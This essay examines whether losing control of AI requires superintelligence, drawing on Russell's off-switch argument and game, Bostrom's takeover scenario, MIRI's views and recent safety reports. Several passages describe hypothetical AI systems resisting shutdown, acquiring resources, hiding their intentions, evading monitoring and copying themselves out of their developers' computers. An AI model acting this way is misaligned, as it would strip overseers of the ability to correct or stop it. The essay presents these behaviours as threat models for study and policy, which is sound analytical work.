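# Whether losing control of AI requires systems smarter than humans

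## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. More recently, California's legislature and the European Commission have both written loss of control into rules for companies that build advanced AI.

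Writers on the subject disagree about how intelligent a system must be before people can lose control of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found three positions. Some researchers appear to place the danger at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than people. Others place it at superintelligence, roughly a machine far beyond the best human minds at nearly everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable" machine and doesn't specify how intelligent it must be. If only a superintelligence can escape human control, the loss of control has not happened yet, though it may be near or far off. If "sufficiently capable" is the right test, somebody has to check whether systems already running meet it.

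Stix and colleagues found two more disagreements. The first is whether the definition refers to losing control or losing oversight. An engineer who watches an AI system delete files but cannot halt it has oversight without control. If the engineer has a working off switch but does not know that anything is wrong, they have some control but no oversight. The second disagreement is whether a loss of control can be reversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, counts only cases with no clear way to regain control. A mishap that engineers fix within hours might therefore qualify under the code but could not under the report.

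Stix and colleagues at Apollo also looked at how older industries define loss of control, but found little that helped. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, in the car industry a car swerving off the line the driver intended, and in nuclear power a chain reaction that ends in an explosion. None of these definitions depends on how intelligent the machine is, but that may not be a good reason to leave intelligence out of the AI definition. Stix and colleagues point out that an AI system might itself drive the loss of control, as an agent pursuing something, which the other industries have not yet had to deal with.

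Other surveys of the field also find that "loss of control" has no agreed meaning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which approaches the subject from safety engineering, reports that some researchers mean a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory, some mean a slow slide into dependence on machines, and some mean trouble with today's AI products. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". The same paper notes that it covers human extinction but also, technically, a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails.

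### The basic terms

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say most of the literature discusses losing control at length without establishing what control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting the system when it acts in unwanted ways. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under their definition, people can lose control over their own affairs without the AI gaining any. They add that control is always relative to somebody. For example, a company may still be able to switch off a system when its customers cannot.

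General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code and analysing data. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one job or a few very similar ones. Human-level AI is general-purpose AI that performs about as well as a capable person across most intellectual tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly higher standard than this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

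The usual meaning of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from original scientific work to good judgement and dealing with other people. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require a system to be far better than people at nearly everything, so a machine that is far better at chemistry than any living chemist but does nothing else well is not a superintelligence.

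A system's capability is what it can do, and how competently, under given conditions. Its propensity is how inclined it is to do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It was still capable of finding its way around, but training had given it a propensity to go to a particular place, when the researchers wanted it to go to the coin.

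That is a small case of misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. It didn't take great intelligence, and nobody would call it a loss of control. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, because a system with a conflicting goal may conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal. But loss of control doesn't strictly require misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a person might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that machines should be freer. Stix and colleagues add malfunctions, which could still happen even if somebody solved misalignment completely.

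Loss of control is active when an AI system acts to evade or undermine human direction, for example by disabling the software that monitors it. It is passive when people hand over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee or reverse them. Passive loss of control does not require the system to outwit anyone, and many definitions leave it out or treat it separately.

### Why "smarter than humans" is not one point on a line

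In July 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score in a contest for some of the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence from the same period that a pop-up advertisement on a website, which an office worker would close before carrying on, could make an AI agent fail an entire task.

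Researchers call this kind of profile "jagged". Examples of particular failures go out of date quickly, and developers may well have fixed that one. The unevenness matters more than any single gap because it means a system doesn't reach human level in everything at once. It may pass the human level in one skill years before it does so in another, so whether it is smarter than humans at a given moment may depend on the skill being compared.

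A system with a few large gaps in its abilities falls short of Bostrom's definition, whatever the gaps are, but some abilities matter more than others for control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists abilities that would matter for an escape: planning and acting autonomously, deceiving people, recognising a test, getting round monitoring, persuading people to act, and making copies of itself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level. A system could in principle be strong in these abilities and weak in others, such as housework, and a test of its general intelligence would then understate the danger. Such a test could just as easily overstate it, since a brilliant mathematical system that loses track of a long plan may be much easier to contain than its exam results suggest.

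### A question about the world and a question about a word

Debates about loss of control often combine a factual question, whether people can lose control of an AI system that is no smarter than humans, with a question of definition, whether the term should specify a level of intelligence.

Hurricanes illustrate the difference between a question about words and a question about facts. Meteorologists use the term only for storms with sustained winds of at least 74 miles an hour. Whether a weaker storm can flood a city depends on rain and drainage, not on what we call it, so people can agree about the flooding and still disagree about the name.

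Which AI systems could escape human control is a separate question from which escapes should be called "loss of control". A researcher might believe that only a superintelligence could escape, yet prefer a definition that doesn't specify a level of intelligence, so that the belief can be tested. Another might think that quite ordinary systems can escape their operators, yet reserve "loss of control" for escapes that end civilisation and call the rest accidents. Both positions are consistent. Trouble arises when people treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. If a definition counts only superintelligent systems, then no escape by a lesser system can be a loss of control, but this follows from the wording and is not evidence about what lesser systems can do.

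Under a broad definition, losing control of AI does not require systems smarter than humans. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI behaviour "far below the level of superintelligence", and that the potential for such scenarios has existed for a long time. They note that this holds for loss of control as they define it. Their definition covers any serious failure to set and achieve one's own goals, so a weak machine can cause a loss of control just by being disruptive. Someone who uses the term only for an AI system that successfully resists its operators can accept all of this and still believe that losing control requires a system smarter than humans.

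A demanding definition of loss of control has a reasonable purpose. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf": if every misbehaving chatbot counts, officials may stop listening and may come to regard the whole subject as speculative. But a definition can separate serious cases from trivial ones without referring to the system's intelligence. Stix and colleagues grade events by how much harm they do and how hard the harm is to interrupt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, limits its subject to catastrophic and existential risks by asking whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Requiring superintelligence is an odd way to exclude trivial cases, because it specifies a suspected cause of the disaster without describing the disaster itself.

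### Enough is not the same as needed

Asking whether losing control of AI requires systems smarter than humans can lead people to confuse sufficient conditions with necessary ones. A condition is sufficient for a result if the result follows whenever the condition holds, and necessary if the result cannot happen without it. A master burglar may be sufficient to empty a house but is not necessary, because an ordinary thief can do it if the door is unlocked.

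To say that superintelligence is sufficient for loss of control is to say that people will lose control of any superintelligent system. To say that it is necessary is to say that people can lose control only of superintelligent systems. This second claim is the superintelligence threshold, and it doesn't follow from the first. Much of the famous writing on the subject, including Bostrom's book, argues that a superintelligence would be very hard to control. Even if that is completely right, it leaves open whether people could lose control of a less intelligent system.

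Superintelligence may not be sufficient either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions that must all be met for an active loss of control. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm, or lets it gain them. Superintelligence would plainly meet the first condition. It might also meet much of the third, since a system that far ahead of people could probably gain access and opportunity itself. It does not obviously supply the propensity, and whether great intelligence tends to come with a dangerous propensity is a separate question.

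On this view, the disagreement over thresholds is mostly about how far the other conditions, such as access, can make up for modest capability. A customer-service chatbot has few ways to escape human control. A system with access to cloud computing has more, including the chance to set up new computing resources or copy itself to outside servers. If broad access can substitute for high intelligence, the level of intelligence at which control fails will vary between deployments, so there will be no single threshold. If some minimum of general ability is needed regardless of access, there is still a threshold, though it might be well below superintelligence.

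Anyone who claims that losing control of AI requires a system smarter than humans has to show that people could keep control of every system below that level, in every setting where one might plausibly be deployed. A single counterexample would refute the claim, but what counts as a counterexample depends on the definition of losing control. If a system with ordinary abilities escaped its operators' control for a weekend before they shut it down, that would refute the claim only if temporary losses count. The claim could be false for temporary losses and true for permanent ones, because escaping control briefly is very different from staying out of control against determined opposition.

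## What does Stuart Russell's essay require of the machine?

Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. His short essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* appeared online in 2021 and then in the 2022 volume *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. Russell uses the words "lose control" twice without defining them, so readers have to infer from his argument how capable he thinks a machine must be for that to happen.

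### From a fixed objective to resistance

Russell's argument begins with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people choose an objective for a machine and the machine looks for actions likely to achieve it. The better it is at choosing such actions, the more intelligent it is under this model. A route planner, for example, gets a destination and finds the best route there. A reinforcement-learning system uses trial and error to learn whatever behaviour earns the most numerical reward over time. Russell points out that the approach is not unique to AI, since control engineers minimise costs and economists maximise profit or welfare in much the same way.

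The standard model works well when the objective is complete, as in chess, where checkmate is all anyone wants from the program. Russell argues that once a machine acts in the wider world, people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about, and the machine will pursue what they did write down. He later called this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food turned to gold too.

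A gap in an AI system's objective could lead it to resist being switched off. In an imaginary case, a company gives a system the single objective of keeping deliveries on time and lets it act on its own. The system ranks every available action by its expected effect on deliveries. A manager then decides to switch it off for a week because it has been overworking the drivers. Deliveries would suffer, so the system ranks any action that prevents the shutdown above doing nothing. It also ranks getting more money, vehicles or computing power highly, since these help with almost any delivery target. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving or growing rich. The drivers' welfare and the manager's right to decide might have counted against these actions, but the company left both out of the objective.

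*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's short version of this argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In his essay, he says more generally that we can expect a "sufficiently capable machine" with a fixed objective to take steps in advance to ensure it succeeds, including acquiring physical and computational resources and defending itself against interference.

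To prevent interference, the delivery system would need more than an objective. It would have to predict that somebody may interfere, find an action that would stop them, and have the access needed to carry it out. Russell uses "agent" for anything that perceives and acts, which is broad enough to include a thermostat, but a thermostat can't predict that you will unplug it and can only turn the heating on or off. Meeting these three requirements doesn't obviously take greater than human intelligence. An office worker of ordinary ability could think of changing a password to keep a project running.

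But people lose control only if the action works and keeps working after they notice. Russell's sentence covers the attempt, not whether it succeeds. His companion essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), defines power, within the standard model, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do. If a sufficiently capable machine is one with that kind of power over the people in charge of it, then whether a machine qualifies depends partly on those people. The delivery system might qualify at a firm with one part-time technician but fall far short at a firm whose security team watches every login.

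Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best players at the board game Go. Later research made that comparison less discouraging. In his July 2023 testimony to the United States Senate, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell described his group's work on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would give a human opponent no trouble. A machine can therefore be rated far above people at a contest and still lose to someone who finds its weakness.

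### Is "sufficiently capable machine" a definition?

Stix and colleagues treat Russell's sentence as a definition of loss of control with no intelligence threshold. They are right about the wording, since Russell names no level of intelligence in the essay. His phrases "more capable machines" and "increasingly capable AI systems" compare machines with other machines, not with people.

Russell's sentence is harder to accept as a definition, because it predicts how a certain kind of machine will behave without defining when people have lost control. If the delivery system tried to block its own shutdown and failed, we couldn't tell from the sentence whether that counted as losing control. The sentence also doesn't specify how little capability would be enough. Someone who believes that only a superintelligence is "sufficiently capable" could agree with all of it, so the phrase is open to the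 charge of being empty.

Just before this sentence, Russell comes closest to describing a complete loss of control, and the machines he has in mind there are smarter than people. He warns that "we may lose control altogether" and cites Alan Turing in support. Turing said in 1951 that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

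Russell leaves out a sentence when he quotes Turing. The scholarly article *Irony with a Point* quotes more of the passage, in which Turing adds that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing then writes that we should "therefore" expect them to take control. Neither advantage requires a machine to be cleverer than a person, since people can copy and restore a mediocre program as easily as a brilliant one. But when Turing mentions these advantages, he is describing machines that have already surpassed us.

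The remark was also brief and informal. It comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk Turing gave on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Russell's essay mistakenly credits it to another of Turing's radio talks from the same year, in which Turing considered how people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *If We Succeed* gives the correct source.

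A machine can outstrip human powers without becoming a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. So even if Turing's remark applies to the whole passage, Stix and colleagues are right that Russell's essay sets no superintelligence threshold. The essay may set a lower threshold, at the point where machines overtake people, but that depends on how much weight to give Turing's remark, which Russell quotes as support and never states as a condition.

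### Gorillas and recommendation algorithms

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), on which the essay draws, is more explicit about intelligence. It introduces the gorilla problem, named after gorillas because their future now depends on what a more intelligent species decides to do. Russell's definition of the problem, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, specifies a high level of intelligence, asking whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains "machines with substantially greater intelligence".

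The gorilla problem concerns what would happen if machines smarter than humans existed. It leaves open whether people could lose control to less capable machines before then. The comparison with gorillas also has limits, because gorillas did not design us and never had a way to switch us off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article adapted from the book, Russell warns that "human-level or superhuman" machines could be catastrophic if they pursue fixed objectives. Despite the headline, he does not limit the warning to superintelligence.

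The essay's main example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which are far less intelligent than humans. They typically aim to maximise clicks or something similar. Russell argues that such an algorithm will learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict, instead of just learning what they like. People with more extreme tastes may be more predictable, so this could be adding to political polarisation. The evidence is limited. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that theoretical analysis and simulations support the idea, but that social media companies' secrecy has prevented large-scale experiments.

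In the essay, Russell uses the recommendation algorithm as an example of technology shaping people when people ought to be shaping technology. He doesn't say that this counts as losing control. If it did, losing control wouldn't require superintelligence, because a recommendation algorithm can't hold a conversation or plan a day. In a second submission to the Senate, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he calls recommendation systems "very simple algorithms" and contrasts them with "more intelligent" systems, which could prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people. He adds that the literature contains many scenarios in which humans lose control "in this way". The recommendation algorithm therefore shows that a simple machine with a badly chosen objective can do harm, but by Russell's account, resisting correction takes more intelligence.

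In his July testimony, however, Russell describes the algorithms as very simple "but protected by very large corporations". An algorithm doesn't have to defend itself if a company has commercial reasons to keep it running. A footnote to the essay makes a similar point by citing Hillis, who compared uncontrollable AI systems to fossil-fuel corporations that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future. If a company's lawyers and lobbyists defend a simple program, the public might find it harder to stop than a much cleverer one that no company protects. The public would then have lost control of the program, though the company could still switch it off.

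### Russell's later statements

In *If We Succeed*, Russell again begins with machines more intelligent than people. He argues that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we face the question of how to keep power forever over things far more powerful than we are. He repeated that question to the Senate twice in 2023.

Yet in the same essay Russell rejects the idea of a single scale on which machines could pass us. He writes that there will be "no single moment" at which AI exceeds human intelligence, because machines' abilities are so uneven. By the time a system is competent at every kind of mental work, he thinks, it will almost certainly be far better than people at many of them, because of computers' advantages in speed and memory. On this view, we should not expect a stage at which general-purpose AI merely equals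 people at everything, and a threshold set at that point would be hard to apply.

Russell's stated conditions for a catastrophe require less than superintelligence. *If We Succeed* requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who cannot specify their preferences perfectly. In a footnote to his written statement of December 2023, Russell discusses films in which machines become conscious and turn on their makers. He writes that consciousness is the wrong worry because "competence is the problem", as it is for someone who loses to a better chess program. The program is better than its opponent only at chess, so the comparison suggests that loss of control depends on whether a machine is better than people at the contest over who directs it.

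Russell's 2023 testimony also raises a problem for the essay's argument. The standard model assumes that people put a fixed objective into the machine, but large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by imitating human writing. Russell suggested that they may pick up human-like goals that nobody chose or can inspect. He cited a conversation in which an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept telling a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him, even when he tried to talk about garden rakes. The chatbot may not have had a goal in any strong sense, and Microsoft dealt with the behavior by limiting conversations to five prompts. It falls well short of the machine in Russell's essay because it had an unwanted tendency but no means of resisting correction.

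Russell told the Senate in July 2023 that nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk, or how to identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to one. Instead of looking for a regulatory threshold, he proposed forbidding certain behaviours in every AI system on the market. Two of these, copying itself and breaking into other computer systems, bear on control. If a system did either, the provider would have to withdraw it at once. In December he called these limits "red lines" and added that every copy of an open-source system should register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

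Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council developed the idea in the Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They list nine possible red lines and explain that a system would undermine human control by copying itself, particularly if it evades shutdown, or by breaking into computers. They mention no level of intelligence, and they want red lines to apply in every context. They add that listing a behaviour does not mean they advocate a law against it, which makes the article more tentative than Russell's own 2023 proposals.

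Russell's red lines show how he thinks people should act when they can't tell which systems are dangerous. A regulator can check whether a system has copied itself without first deciding how intelligent it is. But the red lines don't define loss of control. They also cover defaming real people and impersonating a human, which are different from losing control. And an AI system that made one unauthorised copy of itself before an engineer deleted it would have crossed a line without escaping human control.

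By 2026 Russell was applying his argument to systems that already existed. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports a talk in Paris in which he discussed AI agents escaping, or plotting to escape, human control. He called this behaviour a warning signal that should prompt policymakers to act. That phrase fits the view that machines can start to escape control well before people lose it altogether.

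### The off-switch game

Russell's proposed solution also suggests that he does not see intelligence as the root of the problem. He wants to replace the standard model with machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. He describes this uncertainty as crucial to building systems "of arbitrary intelligence" that are provably beneficial. If he is right, people could keep control even of a superintelligence designed this way.

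The mathematical version of the proposal is the assistance game, played by a person and a robot. The robot's job is to get the person the best outcome, but only the person knows what outcomes are worth to them. The robot starts with probabilities for what the person might want and revises them as it watches the person act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, studied a very simple case in which the person has an off switch that the robot can disable. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the person, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or defer, which means announcing its plan and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

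Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person if they would welcome it and −10 if they would not, and the robot puts the chance that they would welcome it at 0.6. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch working, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

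But people make mistakes. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability p, whether by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10, or 6 − 10p, which is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as p is below 0.4. If the robot becomes more confident and puts the chance that the person would welcome the action at 0.95, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10p, so deferring is better only if p is below 0.05. The robot should then no longer defer to a supervisor who is wrong one time in ten, though it should have before. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

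Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general results. If the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, deferring is optimal only with a perfectly rational person. For people who make mistakes, they derive a formula for the robot's incentive to defer:

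Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the robot expects the action to have, and σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. E[π′] measures how much the person's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose decisions are informative. The second is the value that would be lost by being overruled if the person pressed the switch at random. The robot should defer when Δ is positive.

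Their example of a person who should not have an off switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has a clear task, and the toddler could not tell a fault from a normal turn. The car only needs better information about the decision than the toddler has, which does not require superintelligence.

The model does not include a level of intelligence, but the robot's knowledge relative to the person's matters a great deal. A machine of modest ability can have reason to bypass an inattentive supervisor, while even a brilliant one has reason to wait if it is unsure what its owner wants. The calculation uses the machine's confidence, so a badly designed system that is wrongly sure of itself will also bypass people. The value p is not a measure of the person's intelligence, because even a careful expert will make mistakes if they cannot see what the robot sees. *The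 Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation.

Greater intelligence could still indirectly make control harder to keep in this model. The machine's incentive to defer falls towards zero as its uncertainty about the person's preferences does, and a very intelligent machine might learn those preferences quickly. In the game, that would be harmless if the machine had learned them correctly and knew all the relevant facts. If it hadn't, a person who could no longer stop it would be unable to correct the mistake.

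The off-switch game assumes that the robot can disable its switch, so it cannot show that a weak machine would be able to escape. It models whether the robot would use that ability and leaves out how intelligent a real system would have to be to acquire it. So the lack of an intelligence threshold in the mathematics is only weak evidence that none exists in practice.

The model depends on other strong assumptions. It assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person, which Russell would not assume of a language model with goals that nobody can inspect. It also assumes that the person chooses according to what the action is worth to them. If they pressed the switch at random, deferring to them would never beat the robot's best alternative. The game involves a single decision, with no history and no second attempt. Designers also cannot just make the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot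 that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less for its owner, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

In deriving the formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, according to a "soft-max" rule. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions "typically not realistic". It replaces the formula with a more general one that covers any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The earlier result for a perfectly rational person still holds, because it does not depend on the bell curve.

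Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only by watching whether they press the switch. A real system could read the person's emails or study how other people reacted to similar plans. Such a system might have reason to disable the switch first, then gather this information and decide for itself whether to go ahead.

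## Why do some researchers tie loss of control to superintelligence?

Russell's essay doesn't specify a level of intelligence. Many other writers begin with a machine far more intelligent than people and argue that nobody could control it. The superintelligence threshold is the stronger claim that people can lose control only of such a machine, so it needs a separate argument.

### An argument for the threshold

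The best case for the threshold combines points that different writers make separately:

1. People have power over other agents because people are more intelligent.
2. Human institutions can detect a less intelligent system that escapes, outnumber it and switch it off.
3. Only a system that can out-think all of those institutions together can make its escape permanent.
4. So people can permanently lose control only of a superintelligence.

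Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, relied on the first premise in his *Written statement* to a United States Senate forum (Bourgon, 2023). He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. Bourgon added that people have caused a mass extinction of other species over the last 10,000 years because human goals happened to conflict with those species' interests, not because people were hostile to them. Russell's gorilla problem makes the same comparison.

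But power has sources other than intelligence. A company's directors can dismiss an engineer who is cleverer than all of them, because they control the payroll and the door passes. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a strategy paper that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and criticizes the paper for not explaining exactly how this would happen. The comparison counts against the first premise, because the Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs. Their advantages were steel, horses, local allies and a smallpox epidemic. Even if intelligence were the only source of power, that would give no reason to think that a machine only as intelligent as people couldn't escape human control.

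History gives some support to the second premise. People of ordinary and even exceptional intelligence break out of prison and plot coups, but none has taken over the world. An escaped AI system would also depend on other people's chips, electricity and network connections. But the premise only says that institutions can stop a weaker system, and the conclusion holds only if they succeed every time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how the world would shut down a highly capable system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. The paper suggests computer worms as an analogy, which offers little reassurance. The Conficker worm, which has no intelligence, spread to millions of computers from 2008, and security companies were still finding it years later.

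The argument depends most on the third premise, because of the word "only". Someone who accepts the other two can still think that a weaker system might make its escape permanent in some other way. Huge numbers of fast copies might overwhelm the institutions even if each copy were no cleverer than a person. Or the system might do something irreversible. If an AI system of modest general ability helped to release a virus that killed most of the people who could have switched it off, it would not need to keep outwitting them.

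The third premise also depends on what superintelligence means. Bostrom's definition requires a machine to be far better than the best human brains in virtually every field. A machine could presumably beat the world's security agencies without also being a great novelist, so the premise looks too strong on his definition. Barnett and Scher define artificial superintelligence as AI that can "substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities", such as economic, scientific and military ones. Their definition covers fewer fields, but compares the machine with humanity as a whole. This makes the premise much more plausible, but also brings it close to saying that only a system able to beat humanity can beat humanity. We can infer very little from it about what such a system would look like, or how it would score on a test of general intelligence.

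### From a clever machine to a decisive advantage

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the classic account of how machines could become more intelligent than people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

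Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, and a machine cleverer than any single person might still lose to a government. In his argument, the intelligence explosion removes that limit. But Good treats control as a condition for a good outcome. He doesn't argue that people will lose it, or that they could lose it only to an ultraintelligent machine. His essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

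Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains how a lead in intelligence could turn into permanent control. It could give one AI project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Bostrom argues that whether a project could get this advantage depends on how quickly machines go from roughly human level to superintelligence. If the transition takes hours or days, a project only a few months ahead could complete it before its nearest rival had started. If it takes decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and none would be far enough ahead. A superintelligence might therefore have no decisive advantage if it had to compete with several others of similar strength.

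In Bostrom's main takeover scenario, a machine becomes better than people at AI research and improves itself until it is superintelligent. It hides its intentions while it prepares, then acts openly once people can no longer stop it. He lists six skills that would be especially useful to it: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. A machine that was superhuman at improving its own intelligence could use that skill to acquire the other five.

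The scenario describes what a superintelligence could do, but does not rule out other ways of getting the same advantage. Intelligence is not part of the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. When Barnett and Scher define the term, they give the United States government as an example of a possible holder, although they assume that even a government would need advanced AI to gain such an advantage.

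Bostrom's book also contains a point against the threshold. He concludes that a patient and careful agent could shape the distant future with the abilities humanity has today if it faced no intelligent opposition. On this view, an agent needs superintelligence mainly to overcome the people who oppose it. If they are divided or inattentive, it might need less intelligence.

### What do MIRI's researchers claim?

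Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are probably the best-known writers connecting loss of control with superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know how it would happen. They compare it to playing chess against a top program, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

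Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would be enough to cause disaster, at least until people understand AI much better. They don't claim that disaster requires it, and a story in their book suggests that it doesn't. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it while it is still well short of superintelligence. It spreads and gathers resources, and becomes superintelligent only late in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim to know where the danger begins. They want an international limit on how many advanced chips anyone can run without monitoring, and suggest setting it as low as eight of the best chips from 2024, because they don't know how many would be too many.

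Stix and colleagues, the Apollo researchers who compared definitions, write that Bourgon appears to suggest that loss of control may occur once AI becomes more intelligent than people. They cite his *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, in which he expects human extinction to result from "loss of control to smarter-than-human AI systems". This forecast doesn't rule out the catastrophe happening in other ways. In his Senate statement, Bourgon reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their book, writing that "a loss-of-control scenario will result" if developers build AI that is smarter than people without understanding it much better than they do today.

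The Senate statement also contains a weaker condition. Bourgon wrote that the AI systems of 2023 did not pose an existential threat, but there was a significant chance that near-future systems would, as they became able to do increasingly complex, multi-step tasks without a person involved. A system could meet that condition without being smarter than the people who made it.

Barnett and Scher call loss of control the "default" outcome of superintelligence in the near term, which comes close to saying that superintelligence is sufficient for it. Their report gives the views of MIRI's technical governance team, not of MIRI as a whole. Their glossary defines loss of control as one or more AI systems disempowering humanity in pursuit of undesirable goals, and doesn't mention a level of intelligence. They also write that deploying autonomous, highly capable systems with today's poor understanding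 of their motives would pose an unacceptable risk of humanity losing control.

The glossary does set a very high bar in another way. Barnett and Scher specify that humanity must lose its ability to influence the future for the better, and that losing control of one particular system is not enough. If a misaligned AI copied itself out of a company's computers and people managed to shut it down, they would not call it a loss of control. They would treat it as an emergency and a possible "warning shot", an event that makes the world much more aware of the danger. If you use "loss of control" only for the disempowerment of humanity, and you think only a superintelligence could cause it, you may well write as if loss of control and superintelligence always went together.

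### Necessary, sufficient or just the worst case?

Stix and colleagues group Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside with Bourgon. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and his co-authors write that "we might lose control over AIs as they become more intelligent than we are". This could mean that the danger grows steadily, or that it starts when machines overtake us. Their examples fit the first reading better. They illustrate how difficult control already is with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was posting hateful messages within a day of its release in 2016. They also describe companies and armed forces handing power to AI systems because their rivals are doing so, which would not require the systems to be smarter than people. Hendrycks and his co-authors seem to treat greater intelligence as making loss of control more likely, but not as necessary for it.

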